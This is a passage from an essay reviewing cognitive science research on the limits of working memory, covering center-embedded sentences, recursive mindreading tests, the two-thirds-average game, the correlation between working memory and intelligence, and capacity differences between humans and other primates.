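The same four facts are easy to follow in a right-branching sentence, where each new clause comes at the end: "The boy owned the dog that bit the cat that chased the rat that fled." The reader never has to remember more than one noun while waiting for its verb, so the sentence could go on for several more clauses without adding to the load on memory.

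### Competence and performance

In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky gave an influential explanation of how grammar can allow sentences that nobody can follow. They distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the rules, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with them. English has a rule for putting one clause inside another, and the rule applies again inside the new clause, so competence permits any depth of nesting, but memory limits performance.

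Miller and Chomsky compared understanding nested clauses to doing mental arithmetic. Imagine one machine that stores the rules of arithmetic but has little working space, and another that can do only the sums that fit in the first machine's space. They behave identically until each gets scratch paper. The first can then do longer sums without further instruction, while the second would have to be redesigned. People resemble the first machine, because they too can do more with memory aids.

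Miller and Chomsky also showed that, for a common type of grammar, a device with a fixed memory can understand sentences up to some depth, and that adding memory increases this depth without changing the rules. If people work this way, a mind that knew no more English than we do but had more working memory could understand the rat sentence straight away. The argument doesn't explain why people fail at two levels rather than ten, since a finite memory implies only that some limit exists.

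Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, reject the idea of unlimited competence. They think people learn to handle nested clauses from examples, using a broader ability to learn sequences, and generalise only a little beyond those examples. Their main evidence is that the same kind of nesting is harder in some languages than in others. Memory limits alone could explain this only if speakers of different languages had different working memories, which is very unlikely.

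This is a good argument against a fixed limit that is the same for everyone. It is a weaker argument against the distinction itself, because performance could depend on practice as well as memory. Someone who knows all the rules of chess can still get better at looking ahead with practice.

### What people write and say

*Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 real sentences with more than one level of center-embedding, from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. Written sentences had at most three levels, and even two were practically absent from speech. Wikipedia's article *Center embedding* reports thirteen examples with three levels, from five of the seven languages.

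Karlsson found no examples like the rat sentence, in which the rat is the object of one inner verb and the cat is the object of another. But in 1982 the linguist Anne De Roeck and her colleagues had invented an easy sentence of this type, with two levels of nesting that most readers hardly notice: "example-sentences that people that you know produce are more likely to be accepted".

The kinds of clause and their order also matter. Johnson's *Proof Nets and the Complexity of Processing Center-Embedded Constructions* discusses an observation by Edward Gibson and James Thomas that depth alone can't explain the difficulty. For example, "The owner who the fact that the clerk stole paper worried hired the boss" is much harder to understand than "The fact that the clerk who the boss hired stole paper worried the owner", though both have two levels of nesting.

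Corpus counts alone can't show that memory causes the limit, because right-branching sentences also become rarer as they get deeper. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010) found that each added level of clauses at the end of a sentence is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth level. At that rate, sentences with four levels are about 340 times rarer than sentences with one. Writers may have little need for such long chains. To find out where understanding fails, researchers have to give people nested sentences to read.

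### The missing verb

The sentence "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" has no verb for "the maid", but most English speakers see nothing wrong with it. Many people even prefer it to the complete version, which has "was cleaning every week" after "sent over". The linguist Janet Fodor first noticed this.

In *Memory Limitations and Structural Forgetting*, Gibson and Thomas (1999) asked English speakers to rate sentences whose nested clauses require three verb phrases. People found the sentences just as acceptable when the middle verb phrase was missing, but not when either of the others was. Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald later found that people even preferred the version with the missing verb when both versions were equally long, so length can't explain why the ungrammatical version seems acceptable.

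Gibson and Thomas's explanation is that the reader forgets to expect the middle verb. When she reaches "the service", she is waiting for three verbs. They assume that expecting the main verb takes no memory. The maid's verb and its link back to the apartment take two units of memory each, because two new things, the maid and the service, have come up since she began to expect them. The service's verb and its link back to the maid take one unit each. Six units is too much, so she drops the expectation that takes the most memory, which is the maid's verb.

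If this mistake reflected how memory works in general, speakers of other languages should make it too. *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* (Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues, 2010) tested this in seven experiments with English and German readers. In some experiments, people pressed a key to see each word and could not go back. In others, the whole sentence stayed on the screen while a camera tracked their eyes. Afterwards they answered yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give 50% correct. The table gives results from five of the experiments.

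| Readers | Correct answers, all three verbs | Correct answers, middle verb missing | Version read faster around the last verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one word at a time | 58% | 66% | Verb missing |
| English, whole sentence visible | 55% | 70% | Verb missing |
| English with added commas, one word at a time | 54% | 64% | Verb missing |
| German, one word at a time | 65% | 72% | Complete |
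| German, whole sentence visible | 69% | 71% | Complete |

German readers slowed down when the verb was missing, so they had apparently kept expecting it. Verbs come at the end of German subordinate clauses, which gives German speakers a lot of practice at waiting for them. German also requires commas around these clauses. Adding commas didn't help the English readers, but they had less experience with commas used this way.

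The result supports Christiansen and Chater, since experience with a language seems to have reversed an effect that looked like a shortage of memory. German readers may still have a limit, since they got about a third of the questions on complete sentences wrong. But Vasishth and colleagues warn against reading much into these scores, because they wrote the questions only to keep people attentive, and a complete sentence has one more verb to ask about than an incomplete one.

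### Distance or expectation?

Gibson revised his explanation in 2000. In his dependency locality theory, a verb is harder to process the further it is from the words it belongs with. He measured distance by the number of new people, things and events mentioned in between, counting the verb itself. In the rat sentence with two levels, "chased" belongs with "cat", at a distance of three (dog, bit, chased), and with "rat", at a distance of four. The theory predicts that "chased" is the hardest verb. Leaving out a verb makes the sentence easier because there is less to connect, but the theory doesn't single out the middle verb as clearly as Gibson and Thomas's account did. Neither version predicts the German results.

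A rival theory is that a word is hard to process when the reader doesn't expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability given the preceding words. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. But a reader who remembered the earlier part of a nested sentence perfectly would know that another verb had to come, and shouldn't be surprised by it.

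*A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* (Hahn, Futrell, Levy and Gibson, 2022) combined the two ideas. In its model, the reader forgets some of the earlier words, guesses what they were from her knowledge of the language, and predicts the next word from that guess. The researchers limited the model's memory, in the main results to an average of 10 of the last 20 words. The model learned from Wikipedia which words to keep to make the next word as predictable as possible. It learned to keep recent words and rare ones. It could forget common words such as "that" because they are usually easy to guess.

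Sometimes the guess is wrong. After reading "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient", a reader who has forgotten "that" may remember the words as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is a complete sentence, so she doesn't expect another verb. She is less likely to make this mistake if the sentence begins with "The fact", because "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time and "report" only about 0.7% of the time.

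As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the next verb has a probability of 0.5 if she remembers the beginning correctly and 0.02 if she doesn't. If she is 90% sure of the correct beginning after "fact", the verb's probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.452, or 1.1 bits of surprisal. If she is only 50% sure after "report", the probability is 0.26, or 1.9 bits.

Hahn and colleagues tested the model with 100 English speakers in one experiment and 200 in another. At each step, people chose between the correct next word and one that didn't fit, and the researchers measured how long they took at the last verb. Where the table gives two figures, one is from each experiment.

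| Change to the sentence | Distance theory | Surprisal with perfect memory | Hahn and colleagues' model | Time at the last verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels instead of one | Slower | Not predicted | Slower | 217 and 337 ms slower |
| "Fact" for "report", no inner clause | No effect | Slower | Slower | 297 and 193 ms slower |
| "Fact" for "report", with inner clauses | No effect | No effect | Faster | 166 and 105 ms faster |
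| "Annoyed" for "cured" as the doctor's verb | No effect | No effect | Slower | 96 ms slower |

The last two rows decide between the theories. A report can annoy a patient but not cure one, so "annoyed" makes the wrong reconstruction more plausible. Neither older theory predicts that this plausibility, or the choice of first noun, affects the last verb. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, though. The 166-millisecond effect, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 297 milliseconds.

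Two simpler kinds of memory did worse than the one the model had learned. The model predicted only the effect of the noun when it lost all words at the same rate, and only the effect of depth when it retained just the last few words perfectly.

In a third experiment, people had to finish sentences such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…". In English, Spanish and German, they left out a verb more often after nouns like "report" than after nouns like "fact". So German speakers can also lose track of a verb, at least when they have to supply it themselves.

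Researchers can still adjust the new model to fit the data by changing how many of the last 20 words it keeps. The model predicts the observed pattern only when this number is more than about 4 and less than about 17, and the researchers haven't yet matched the number to individual people's memories. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) nevertheless singles the model out for praise, because the researchers derived its pattern of forgetting from a general principle instead of fitting it to reading times.

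There is also evidence that unfinished clauses themselves make reading harder. *Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) found that people read more slowly when they are waiting for more words or have more incomplete links to remember, even after accounting for how predictable each word is. This fits Gibson's idea of a storage cost, though the study measured predictability with a language model that had the full text, not a lossy memory of it.

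Early theories treated the reader's memory as a stack with room for only a few unfinished clauses. A limited stack would explain why deep nesting is hard, but not why nested clauses are easier to follow after "fact" than after "report". Hahn and colleagues' results suggest that people rebuild the structure of a sentence from imperfect memories. With room for 17 or more words, their model behaves much like a reader with perfect memory. So on this account too, a better memory would remove most of the difficulty without any new grammar.

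### Paper, rereading and practice

*Multilinear Grammar* (2016) suggests that people can nest clauses more deeply in writing because paper and screens extend their memory and give them more time. Karlsson's history of multiple centre-embedding fits this, as he traces it to the beginnings of written prose, in authors such as Aristotle, Cicero and Livy.

The English readers who could look back as often as they liked still answered only 55% of the questions about complete sentences correctly. They might have done better with a method. In the rat sentence, a reader can find the first verb, pair it with the noun just before it, cross out both, and repeat. This gives "the boy owned", "the dog bit", "the cat chased" and "the rat fled", and the reader never has to remember more than one pair at a time.

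Someone who has never seen a sentence with three levels of nesting can use this method, which supports Miller and Chomsky's view that people know a general rule. Christiansen and Chater could reply that she is solving a puzzle, which is weak evidence of how she normally understands language.

Practice helps most with shallow nesting. Christiansen and Chater cite experiments in which training improved the understanding of sentences with one level of nesting, both in adults and in children aged three and four. With two levels, training and clues from meaning made little difference. More educated people understand complex nested sentences better, but education may not be the cause. It would be useful to know the effect of hundreds of hours of practice, which SF needed to recall 82 digits.

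Writers can often avoid the problem by rewording. Miller and Chomsky's example is "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious", which becomes "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left". The second version has the same content and puts much less strain on memory. A mind that could take in the first version at a glance would read such sentences faster than a person, but it wouldn't learn anything from them that a person couldn't learn from the reworded versions.

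## How many layers of "she thinks that he thinks" can people follow?

The sentence "Amy knows that Sheila wants John to think she hasn't noticed" is right-branching, so its grammar puts little strain on memory. The situation can still be hard to follow, because each person's thought is about someone else's thought. Psychologists use the term "mindreading" for working out what other people think, want or feel. Its order is the number of mental states nested one inside another.

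*The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues, 2015) used a story that adds one layer of mindreading at a time. In the story, John has a crush on his coworker Sheila. She notices, but agrees with her friend Amy to act as if she hadn't. The story also explains how the characters are connected.

| Order | True statement about minds | Matched statement about relationships |
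|---|---|---|
| 1 | John likes Sheila | Mike is Sheila's supervisor |
| 2 | Sheila knows that John likes her | Courtney is Sheila's supervisor's boss |
| 3 | John thinks Sheila hasn't realised that he likes her | John is Sheila's supervisor's boss's assistant |
| 4 | Sheila wants John to think she hasn't realised that he likes her | Tim is Sheila's supervisor's boss's assistant's best friend |
| 5 | Amy knows that Sheila wants John to think she hasn't realised that he likes her | Amy is Sheila's supervisor's boss's assistant's best friend's girlfriend |

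The test presents each statement with a false version, such as "Amy doesn't know that…", and the participant picks the true one. Someone who has forgotten the story should fail the questions about relationships as well as those about what characters think or know. If she fails only the second kind, poor memory for the story is unlikely to be the reason.

Some researchers also count the participant's own belief about the story, which raises every order by one. The orders given here include only the characters' mental states.

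### The drop at the fifth order

In 1998, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall tested 77 undergraduates with five stories, asking some questions about what the characters thought and others about plain facts. According to *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016), errors about facts did not rise steeply as the questions included more details, but errors about minds did, from relatively few up to the fourth order to almost 60% at the fifth. Participants were choosing between two statements, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%.

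Dunbar (2008), in *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes*, concluded that adults have a natural limit at what he calls fifth order, or fourth order if only the characters are counted. About two-thirds of people have their limit at or below fifth order, and about three-quarters at or below sixth. In his example, *Othello*, the audience has to believe that Iago wants Othello to imagine that Desdemona loves Cassio. Dunbar adds another order because Othello also has to imagine that Cassio loves her back. But Othello imagines both loves at the same depth, so the second doesn't obviously add a layer.

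Scores on these tests seem to be related to people's social lives. Stiller and Dunbar (2007), in *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size*, found that mindreading scores better predicted the size of people's innermost circle of friends, while memory scores better predicted the size of a wider circle of frequent contacts. This suggests that the two kinds of question measure different things. It doesn't show that mindreading limits the number of friends, since having more friends could also give people more practice at mindreading. Hirashima and Igarashi, in *Is Mentalizing Essential to Predict Human Network Size?*, find no rigorous evidence that mindreading directly supports people's active networks.

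### Success at seven orders

O'Grady and colleagues examined a standard set of 50 questions about minds used in this research and found that 7 had no answer in the story. Another 13 were easier than they looked. In one supposedly fourth-order question, Simon imagines that Betty wants to marry Edward, but that Edward wants to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. This is a list of separate claims, none more than two layers deep. The questions about facts listed details without nesting them, so people might have done worse on the questions about minds simply because nesting is hard.

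Wrong answers did not always mean that someone had lost track, either. In a story that van Duijn discusses, Sam asks his colleague Henry where he can buy a tax disc, and Henry directs him to a post office. People then had to judge whether Henry knew that Sam believed Henry knew where it was. The test counted "true" as correct, and 17 of 25 people chose it. But the story never mentions whether Henry thought about this, and the instructions were to answer "false" if the story didn't give the answer, so some of the other eight may have been following instructions.

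O'Grady and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with questions up to the seventh order, and tested 66 students. Each story was either acted on film or narrated, and so were the two possible answers to each question. When the answers were acted, the students watched two short scenes and chose the one consistent with the story. The students got about 90% of the questions right, with no detectable decline from the first order to the seventh.

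The researchers had expected acted scenes to help, because people normally read minds by watching and listening to others, not by judging statements about them. But the students also did well when both story and answers were narrated, so acting can't explain why they did so much better than the undergraduates in 1998. They did worst when narrated answers followed an acted story, perhaps because they had to put what they had seen into words, though the researchers leave the reason open. As the order rose, students replayed every kind of answer more often except acted answers about minds, which is tentative evidence that those took less effort.

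### Right answers from half the chain

A student can answer the fifth-order question about Amy by remembering that Amy is in on the plan. The student has to understand the plan when Sheila makes it, but can then remember it as a single chunk containing four layers. The sixth-order question, whether Victor knows that Amy knows about the plan, then has only three parts. This is a good way to follow a story, but it means that success at seven orders doesn't show that anyone can keep seven unfinished layers in mind.

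In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) identified another shortcut, which is to follow only part of the chain. They took a ninth-order true-or-false question from an earlier test and shortened it in all 16 possible ways, by starting from either end and stopping early. Fourteen of the shortened questions had the same answer as the full one. They found similar problems in more than half of the questions in that test and in O'Grady and colleagues' test. Testing a language model with true-or-false questions like these has the same problem.

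Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one of them, a boy's drawing keeps moving.

| Where the drawing goes | Who learns of it together |
|---|---|
| Peter leaves it in a box in the garden | Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran |
| While he is away, his sister Mary hides it behind a bush | Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran |
| The wind blows it under the car | Mum, Dad, Gran |
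| After Mum leaves, Dad tells Mary to put it in the kitchen | Mary, Dad, Gran |
| On the way, Gran suggests Mum's study instead | Mary, Gran |
| Mary and Peter leave it in the living room | Mary, Peter |
| Peter hides it in his bedroom and tells Mum | Peter, Mum |

The fifth-order question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. Gran thinks it is in the study. Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is in the kitchen. Mum left before the kitchen came up, so she thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is under the car. Adding Mary to the chain changes the answer to the bush, and adding Peter changes it to the box. Participants chose from seven places, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

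| Fifth-order questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Older stories, first study | 80% |
| New stories, first study | 17% |
| New stories, second study | 15% |
| New stories, second study, with help and a bonus | 45% |

In the first study, all 66 people read both kinds of story. The second included 60 people, half of whom got help. The researchers offered this half £10 for answering everything correctly, encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper, and asked them about Gran alone before adding the others one by one. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money, the paper and the gradual questions. In both studies, people could reread the story while they answered, so their mistakes weren't due to forgetting it.

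These scores may underestimate what people can do with simpler material. The new stories had five characters instead of four, and the drawing moved so often that adults made mistakes even on second-order questions, which many five- and six-year-olds can answer about simple stories. Still, the drop from 80% to 17% makes the older scores poor evidence that people can follow a whole chain.

A reader can also answer the question about the drawing without nesting anything. In this story, the answer is always the last place that everyone in the chain learned about together, which is under the car for Mum, Dad and Gran, and the box for all five. Someone who notices this can check the names against the list of places, and adding a sixth person would hardly make it harder. The method would fail if one person secretly watched another, because people would then know things about each other's knowledge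 that they didn't learn together.

A fixed ceiling at the fourth or fifth order is hard to defend, because the same adults can pass or fail a fifth-order question depending on whether the story lets them treat several layers as one item or skip some.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists study similar reasoning with a game that Rosemarie Nagel used in experiments published in 1995. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else works this out, the best guess is two-thirds of 33, or 22. The next steps give 15 and 10, and the tenth step from 50 is the first to fall below 1. If everyone reasons this way without limit, and expects the others to do so, they all pick 0.

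When people play only once, most pick a number between 20 and 35, according to Wilson and colleagues. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong estimated in 2004 that, across many games, players take about one and a half steps on average. In their model, each player thinks that everyone else takes fewer steps than she does, but not always exactly one fewer. An average of 1.5 steps implies that about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one and 25% take two. A player who takes two steps then expects 40% of her opponents to pick at random and 60% to pick 33. She therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27, instead of the 22 she would pick if she expected everyone else to take one step.

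She may be able to think further than her guess suggests. Suppose she sees at once that perfect reasoners would all choose 0, but expects the people in the room to average 30. Her best guess is 20, and choosing 0 would probably lose. *Misunderstandings* (Weizsäcker, 2023) makes the general point that beliefs about beliefs can affect what someone does only through her lower-order beliefs. In this game, she only needs to estimate the average, so her thoughts about other people's thoughts matter only if they change that estimate.

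Her guess therefore reflects her expectations of other people as well as her own ability. An experimenter could separate the two by telling her that she is playing against mathematicians who know the game. If she then guesses much lower, her first guess did not show her limit. Wilson and colleagues report that some groups with strong analytical skills or large rewards have averaged four or five steps. But members of an analytical group may also expect more of one another, so their higher average may not be due to ability alone.

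Guesses also fall towards 0 when people play repeatedly, even if nobody thinks more deeply. If the average in one round is 30, a player who reasons two steps from there guesses 13. If everyone does this, two steps in the next round lead to 6. Players start each round from the previous average without repeating the reasoning that led to it, much as a mathematician uses a theorem without proving it again.

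### Minds or nesting?

Kinderman and colleagues' results suggested that stacked mental states are harder than other things people have to remember. O'Grady and colleagues mostly didn't find this when they matched questions about mental states with questions about chains of relationships, such as "Sheila's supervisor's boss". Students did about as well on both overall, and slightly worse on mental states only when the story was narrated. Wilson and colleagues also think mindreading is not a special case. They compare it with nested clauses and strategic games, where people rarely go beyond one or two levels, and suggest that working memory limits all three.

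That explanation is plausible, but the three measures are only loosely comparable. Counts of nested clauses show what people choose to write, guesses in a game depend on what players expect of one another, and scores on stories depend on how well the layers can be grouped. A stronger test would give the same people matched tasks of all three kinds and also measure their working memory capacity. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) argue in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that researchers have concentrated on whether people have the concepts for mindreading and neglected how well they use them. Miller and Chomsky drew the same distinction between competence and performance in grammar.

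Ordinary conversation is hard to explain if people can follow only a few layers. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that a speaker intends her listener to recognise that she intends to tell him something. If people had to work through all these intentions for every remark, even small talk would require several orders of mindreading. Some researchers propose a specialised ability that works only for communication, which the story tests would not measure. Others doubt that listeners work through the layers at all.

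Van Duijn takes the second view. When two people talk in the rain, both know that it is raining, both know that the other knows, and so on without end, but neither has to think about these layers. They can treat the rain as something they both know, and consider each other's thoughts separately only when there is a misunderstanding. People seldom spell out the layers in speech either. Van Duijn reports that a collection of 10 million words of spoken Dutch contains no sentence with four or more stacked mental states.

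## Do differences in capacity explain differences in intelligence between people and between species?

If a larger working memory leads to better thinking, adults who can hold six items in mind should solve unfamiliar problems better than adults who can hold only two, and humans should have a larger working memory than chimpanzees.

### The correlation with fluid intelligence

In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) tested 2,144 people across four studies and found that working memory correlated with reasoning at 0.80 to 0.90. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes one of their tasks. A person sees the letters H, N and C, followed by the instruction "add 4", and has to move each letter four places along the alphabet to get L, R and G. Moving one letter is easy, but it is hard to remember L while working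 out R, and then both while working out G.

Part of that correlation may come from the choice of tests. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* points out that some tests of the two abilities had similar content. Kyllonen and Christal measured reasoning partly with arithmetic problems and working memory partly with mental arithmetic, so someone good at arithmetic would have done well on both.

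Later estimates of the correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence vary widely. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found an average of 0.48. In replies published the same year, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway found a median of 0.72 across 14 data sets, and Klaus Oberauer and colleagues got 0.85 when they reanalysed Ackerman's data after changing which tasks counted as measures of working memory. By these estimates, working memory accounts for 23%, 52% or 72% of the differences between people in fluid intelligence (the square of each correlation).

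The main reason for the gap is that 0.48 is a correlation between test scores, while the two higher figures are correlations between latent factors. A latent factor is an estimate of the ability behind several tests. Any single score also depends on things that have nothing to do with that ability, such as a lapse of attention or a knack for remembering letters. Researchers therefore give people several tests of each ability and keep only what the tests have in common. If each score depends on the ability and on unrelated noise, then

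correlation between scores = correlation between abilities × L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the correlations of each score with the ability it measures. Suppose that both are 0.75. A correlation of 0.85 between the abilities then shrinks to 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.48 between the scores. The value of 0.75 is made up, but it shows that Ackerman's and Oberauer's figures could describe the same relationship.

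The latent correlation can also be too high, because the method removes influences that affect only one test but keeps any that affect all of them. If some people don't try hard, they will do badly on all the memory and reasoning tests, and the two factors will seem more closely related than they are.

### What the memory tests measure

Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2025), in *Complex span and the n‑back lack convergent validity*, discuss newer data from 1,272 people who took two common kinds of working memory test. In a complex span task, people alternate between doing a simple exercise, such as judging whether a sentence makes sense, and seeing an item to remember. In an n-back task, they see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier.

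Psychologists often use complex span and n-back tasks interchangeably to measure working memory, but the latent correlation between the two was only 0.45. Each correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than with the other, at 0.66 for complex span and 0.74 for n-back. Together they accounted for 68% of the variance in fluid intelligence.

Oliver Wilhelm and colleagues reanalysed the same data, treating all the memory tests as measures of a single ability, and found that it had a correlation of 0.97 with fluid intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues object that this model makes special allowance for the similarity of some pairs of tests but not others. They also show that the changes that would most improve the model's fit would make it more like their own, which has two abilities. Their objection seems fair, but the same 1,272 people's scores can give a correlation of 0.66 or 0.97 depending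 on how they are modelled, so this method can't settle whether working memory and fluid intelligence are nearly the same thing.

It's also unclear whether these correlations depend much on how many items people can hold. Most people can easily remember three items, yet a 3-back task is hard. Burgoyne and colleagues think the difficulty comes from constantly discarding old items to make way for new ones. Unsworth and Engle (2005) found that complex span scores correlate with fluid abilities as strongly on two-item lists as on longer ones, though almost everyone can hold two items. *Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) favours theories in which working memory matters because it binds elements into relations, over theories that treat it as a device for storage and processing.

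Neurological patients also show that the ability to repeat back a list is not essential for reasoning. Conway, Getz and colleagues, in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, describe studies from around 1970 of people who could repeat back only two digits but performed fairly normally on a wide range of complex tasks. These patients may have lost only a store for spoken words and digits, so digit span can be a poor measure of how much someone can think about at once.

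The correlation among people therefore supports Bostrom's claim less than it seems to. It may show that people who are good at managing a few items are also good at reasoning, but we can infer little from that about a mind that could hold twenty. We also can't tell from the correlation whether people with higher scores have thoughts that others can't have, or just make fewer mistakes on the same problems.

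### Overloading and training working memory

Experimenters can try to reduce or increase working memory to see whether reasoning changes. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an attempt to reduce it. Sixty people solved matrix problems, finding the missing piece of a pattern, while doing one of four other tasks. Scores fell when this second task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. The type of second task accounted for 15% of the differences in matrix scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with complex span tasks instead of matrices, the type of second task accounted for 40% of the differences in span scores.

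The researchers concluded that working memory affects how well people do on intelligence tests, but that other things must matter too. The second conclusion is less secure, because people can look back at a matrix problem but not at a list they were supposed to remember. The same distraction could therefore lower matrix scores less than memory scores, even if both tests relied on the same ability.

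In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training working memory had raised fluid intelligence. Their participants practised a dual n-back task, in which people follow two series at once, usually spoken letters and positions on a screen. They trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They then improved more on matrix problems than people who had not trained, and more days of training led to a larger gain. But they did not improve more than the untrained group on reading span, a standard complex span task, which is odd if the training had enlarged their working memory.

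The comparison groups in this study had not trained between the two tests, so the trained participants might have improved because they expected to or tried harder. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes two later experiments in which some of the comparison groups also trained. In one, people practised an n-back task that became harder as they improved. After 20 days they were 44% better at it, but had gained no more on matrix problems than people who had practised at a fixed difficulty. In the other, the comparison group practised searching for targets on a screen. The n-back group's scores went down on six of eight measures of fluid intelligence.

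In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 studies of working memory training. They measured the benefit in standard deviations, each equal to 15 points on an IQ scale.

| Test after training | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | about 0.8 |
| Other working memory tasks | about 0.3 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | less than 0.1 |

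More varied programmes have not clearly done better. Some showed promising early results, but in one study even five weeks of intensive practice on a range of tasks had no sizeable effect on other abilities.

These results refute the idea that a few weeks of memory games will make people noticeably more intelligent. They are weaker evidence against the idea that capacity causes intelligence, because the training may not have increased capacity. SF's digit span rose without any apparent growth in his working memory. The trainees may also have learned tricks that worked on similar tasks.

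But if the benefit of 0.3 on other memory tasks did reflect a real increase in capacity, and capacity determined fluid intelligence as closely as a correlation of 0.85 suggests, reasoning scores should have risen by about 0.25, or nearly 4 IQ points. They rose by less than half of that. So either the training didn't increase capacity, or increasing capacity improves reasoning less than the correlation implies. These results don't show what doubling a person's working memory would do, since no training programme has come close to doing that.

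### The capacity theory of human uniqueness

Differences between species are much larger than any that training can produce. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans became so different from other primates through a general increase in capacity rather than a new mental ability. They define capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. This includes working memory, how quickly an animal learns, and how much it remembers for years. They make no claim about differences between people, so their theory doesn't depend on the correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence.

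Many researchers have proposed that a single ability sets humans apart, such as language, mindreading or reasoning about causes. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that humans also do better than other species on simple tasks that have little to do with any of these.

| Task | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd object out of three, with 90% accuracy | Monkeys 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208 | Ages 3 to 5: 203 trials; age 6: 96 |
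| Learn to tell sequences apart, with 90% accuracy | Macaques 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Reproduce a sequence of positions better than chance | Baboons, up to 4 positions | Up to 6 positions |
| Keep track of face-down cards in a matching game | Chimpanzees and macaques, fewer than 4 cards | 12 cards |

In the odd-object task, an animal finds food under whichever object differs from the other two. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. The paper reports that the younger children needed a fifth as many trials as the chimpanzees, but its figures work out to about an eleventh. A review of 108 experiments on sequences, covering 14 species, also found that humans needed far fewer trials than other animals.

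These comparisons aren't entirely fair to the animals. A four-year-old has played games with adults, knows words such as "same" and "different", and can guess what the experimenter wants. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that teaching accounts for part of children's advantage, but think children also learn faster to begin with. The results also suggest that working memory in the narrow sense may not be the most important difference. The longest sequences humans could reproduce were only two positions longer than the baboons' longest, but young children learned the odd-object rule with less than a tenth of the practice chimpanzees needed.

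The theory's most ambitious claim is that such differences of degree can produce differences in kind. To support this, Cantlon and Piantadosi rely partly on a computational argument, that a learner who remembers too few items can't find some patterns, and partly on child development. Children can handle one-variable relations at about age one, two-variable relations at two, three-variable relations at five and four-variable relations at eleven. An analogy such as "a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse" relates four things, and apes usually fail at such tasks.

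The same paper also suggests that children become able to relate four items between the ages of three and five. The two claims may refer to different kinds of task, but a gap of six years or more shows how hard it is to date the change. Children also learn thousands of words during that time, so their progress needn't be due to a growing capacity. The link with mindreading has a similar weakness. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle complex relations accounts for 80% of the improvement with age on tests of understanding that someone else can be mistaken. The two abilities might develop together because one makes the other possible, or because both depend on something else that improves at that age.

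A study of a bonobo and a child raised with similar experience of language is easier to interpret. Both learned to use a keyboard of symbols and to follow spoken English. Over nine months of testing from the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo understood more than he produced. He knew the difference between putting water in the Coke and putting Coke in the water, so he had some grasp of word order. But he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". That request has simple grammar but an extra object to remember, so his difficulty fits a shortage of capacity better than a complete lack of grammar, though the study included only one bonobo and one child.

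### The chimpanzee who beat students

One well-known experiment seems to contradict the theory. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered numerals better than university students. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the participant had to touch in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got roughly 80% of the trials right and the students about 40%.

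Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the same task, and both reached his level of accuracy. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees who had practised a numeral task four times a week for a year. Their scores were generally within the human range with five numerals, but with six they got 65% right, compared with 80% for humans.

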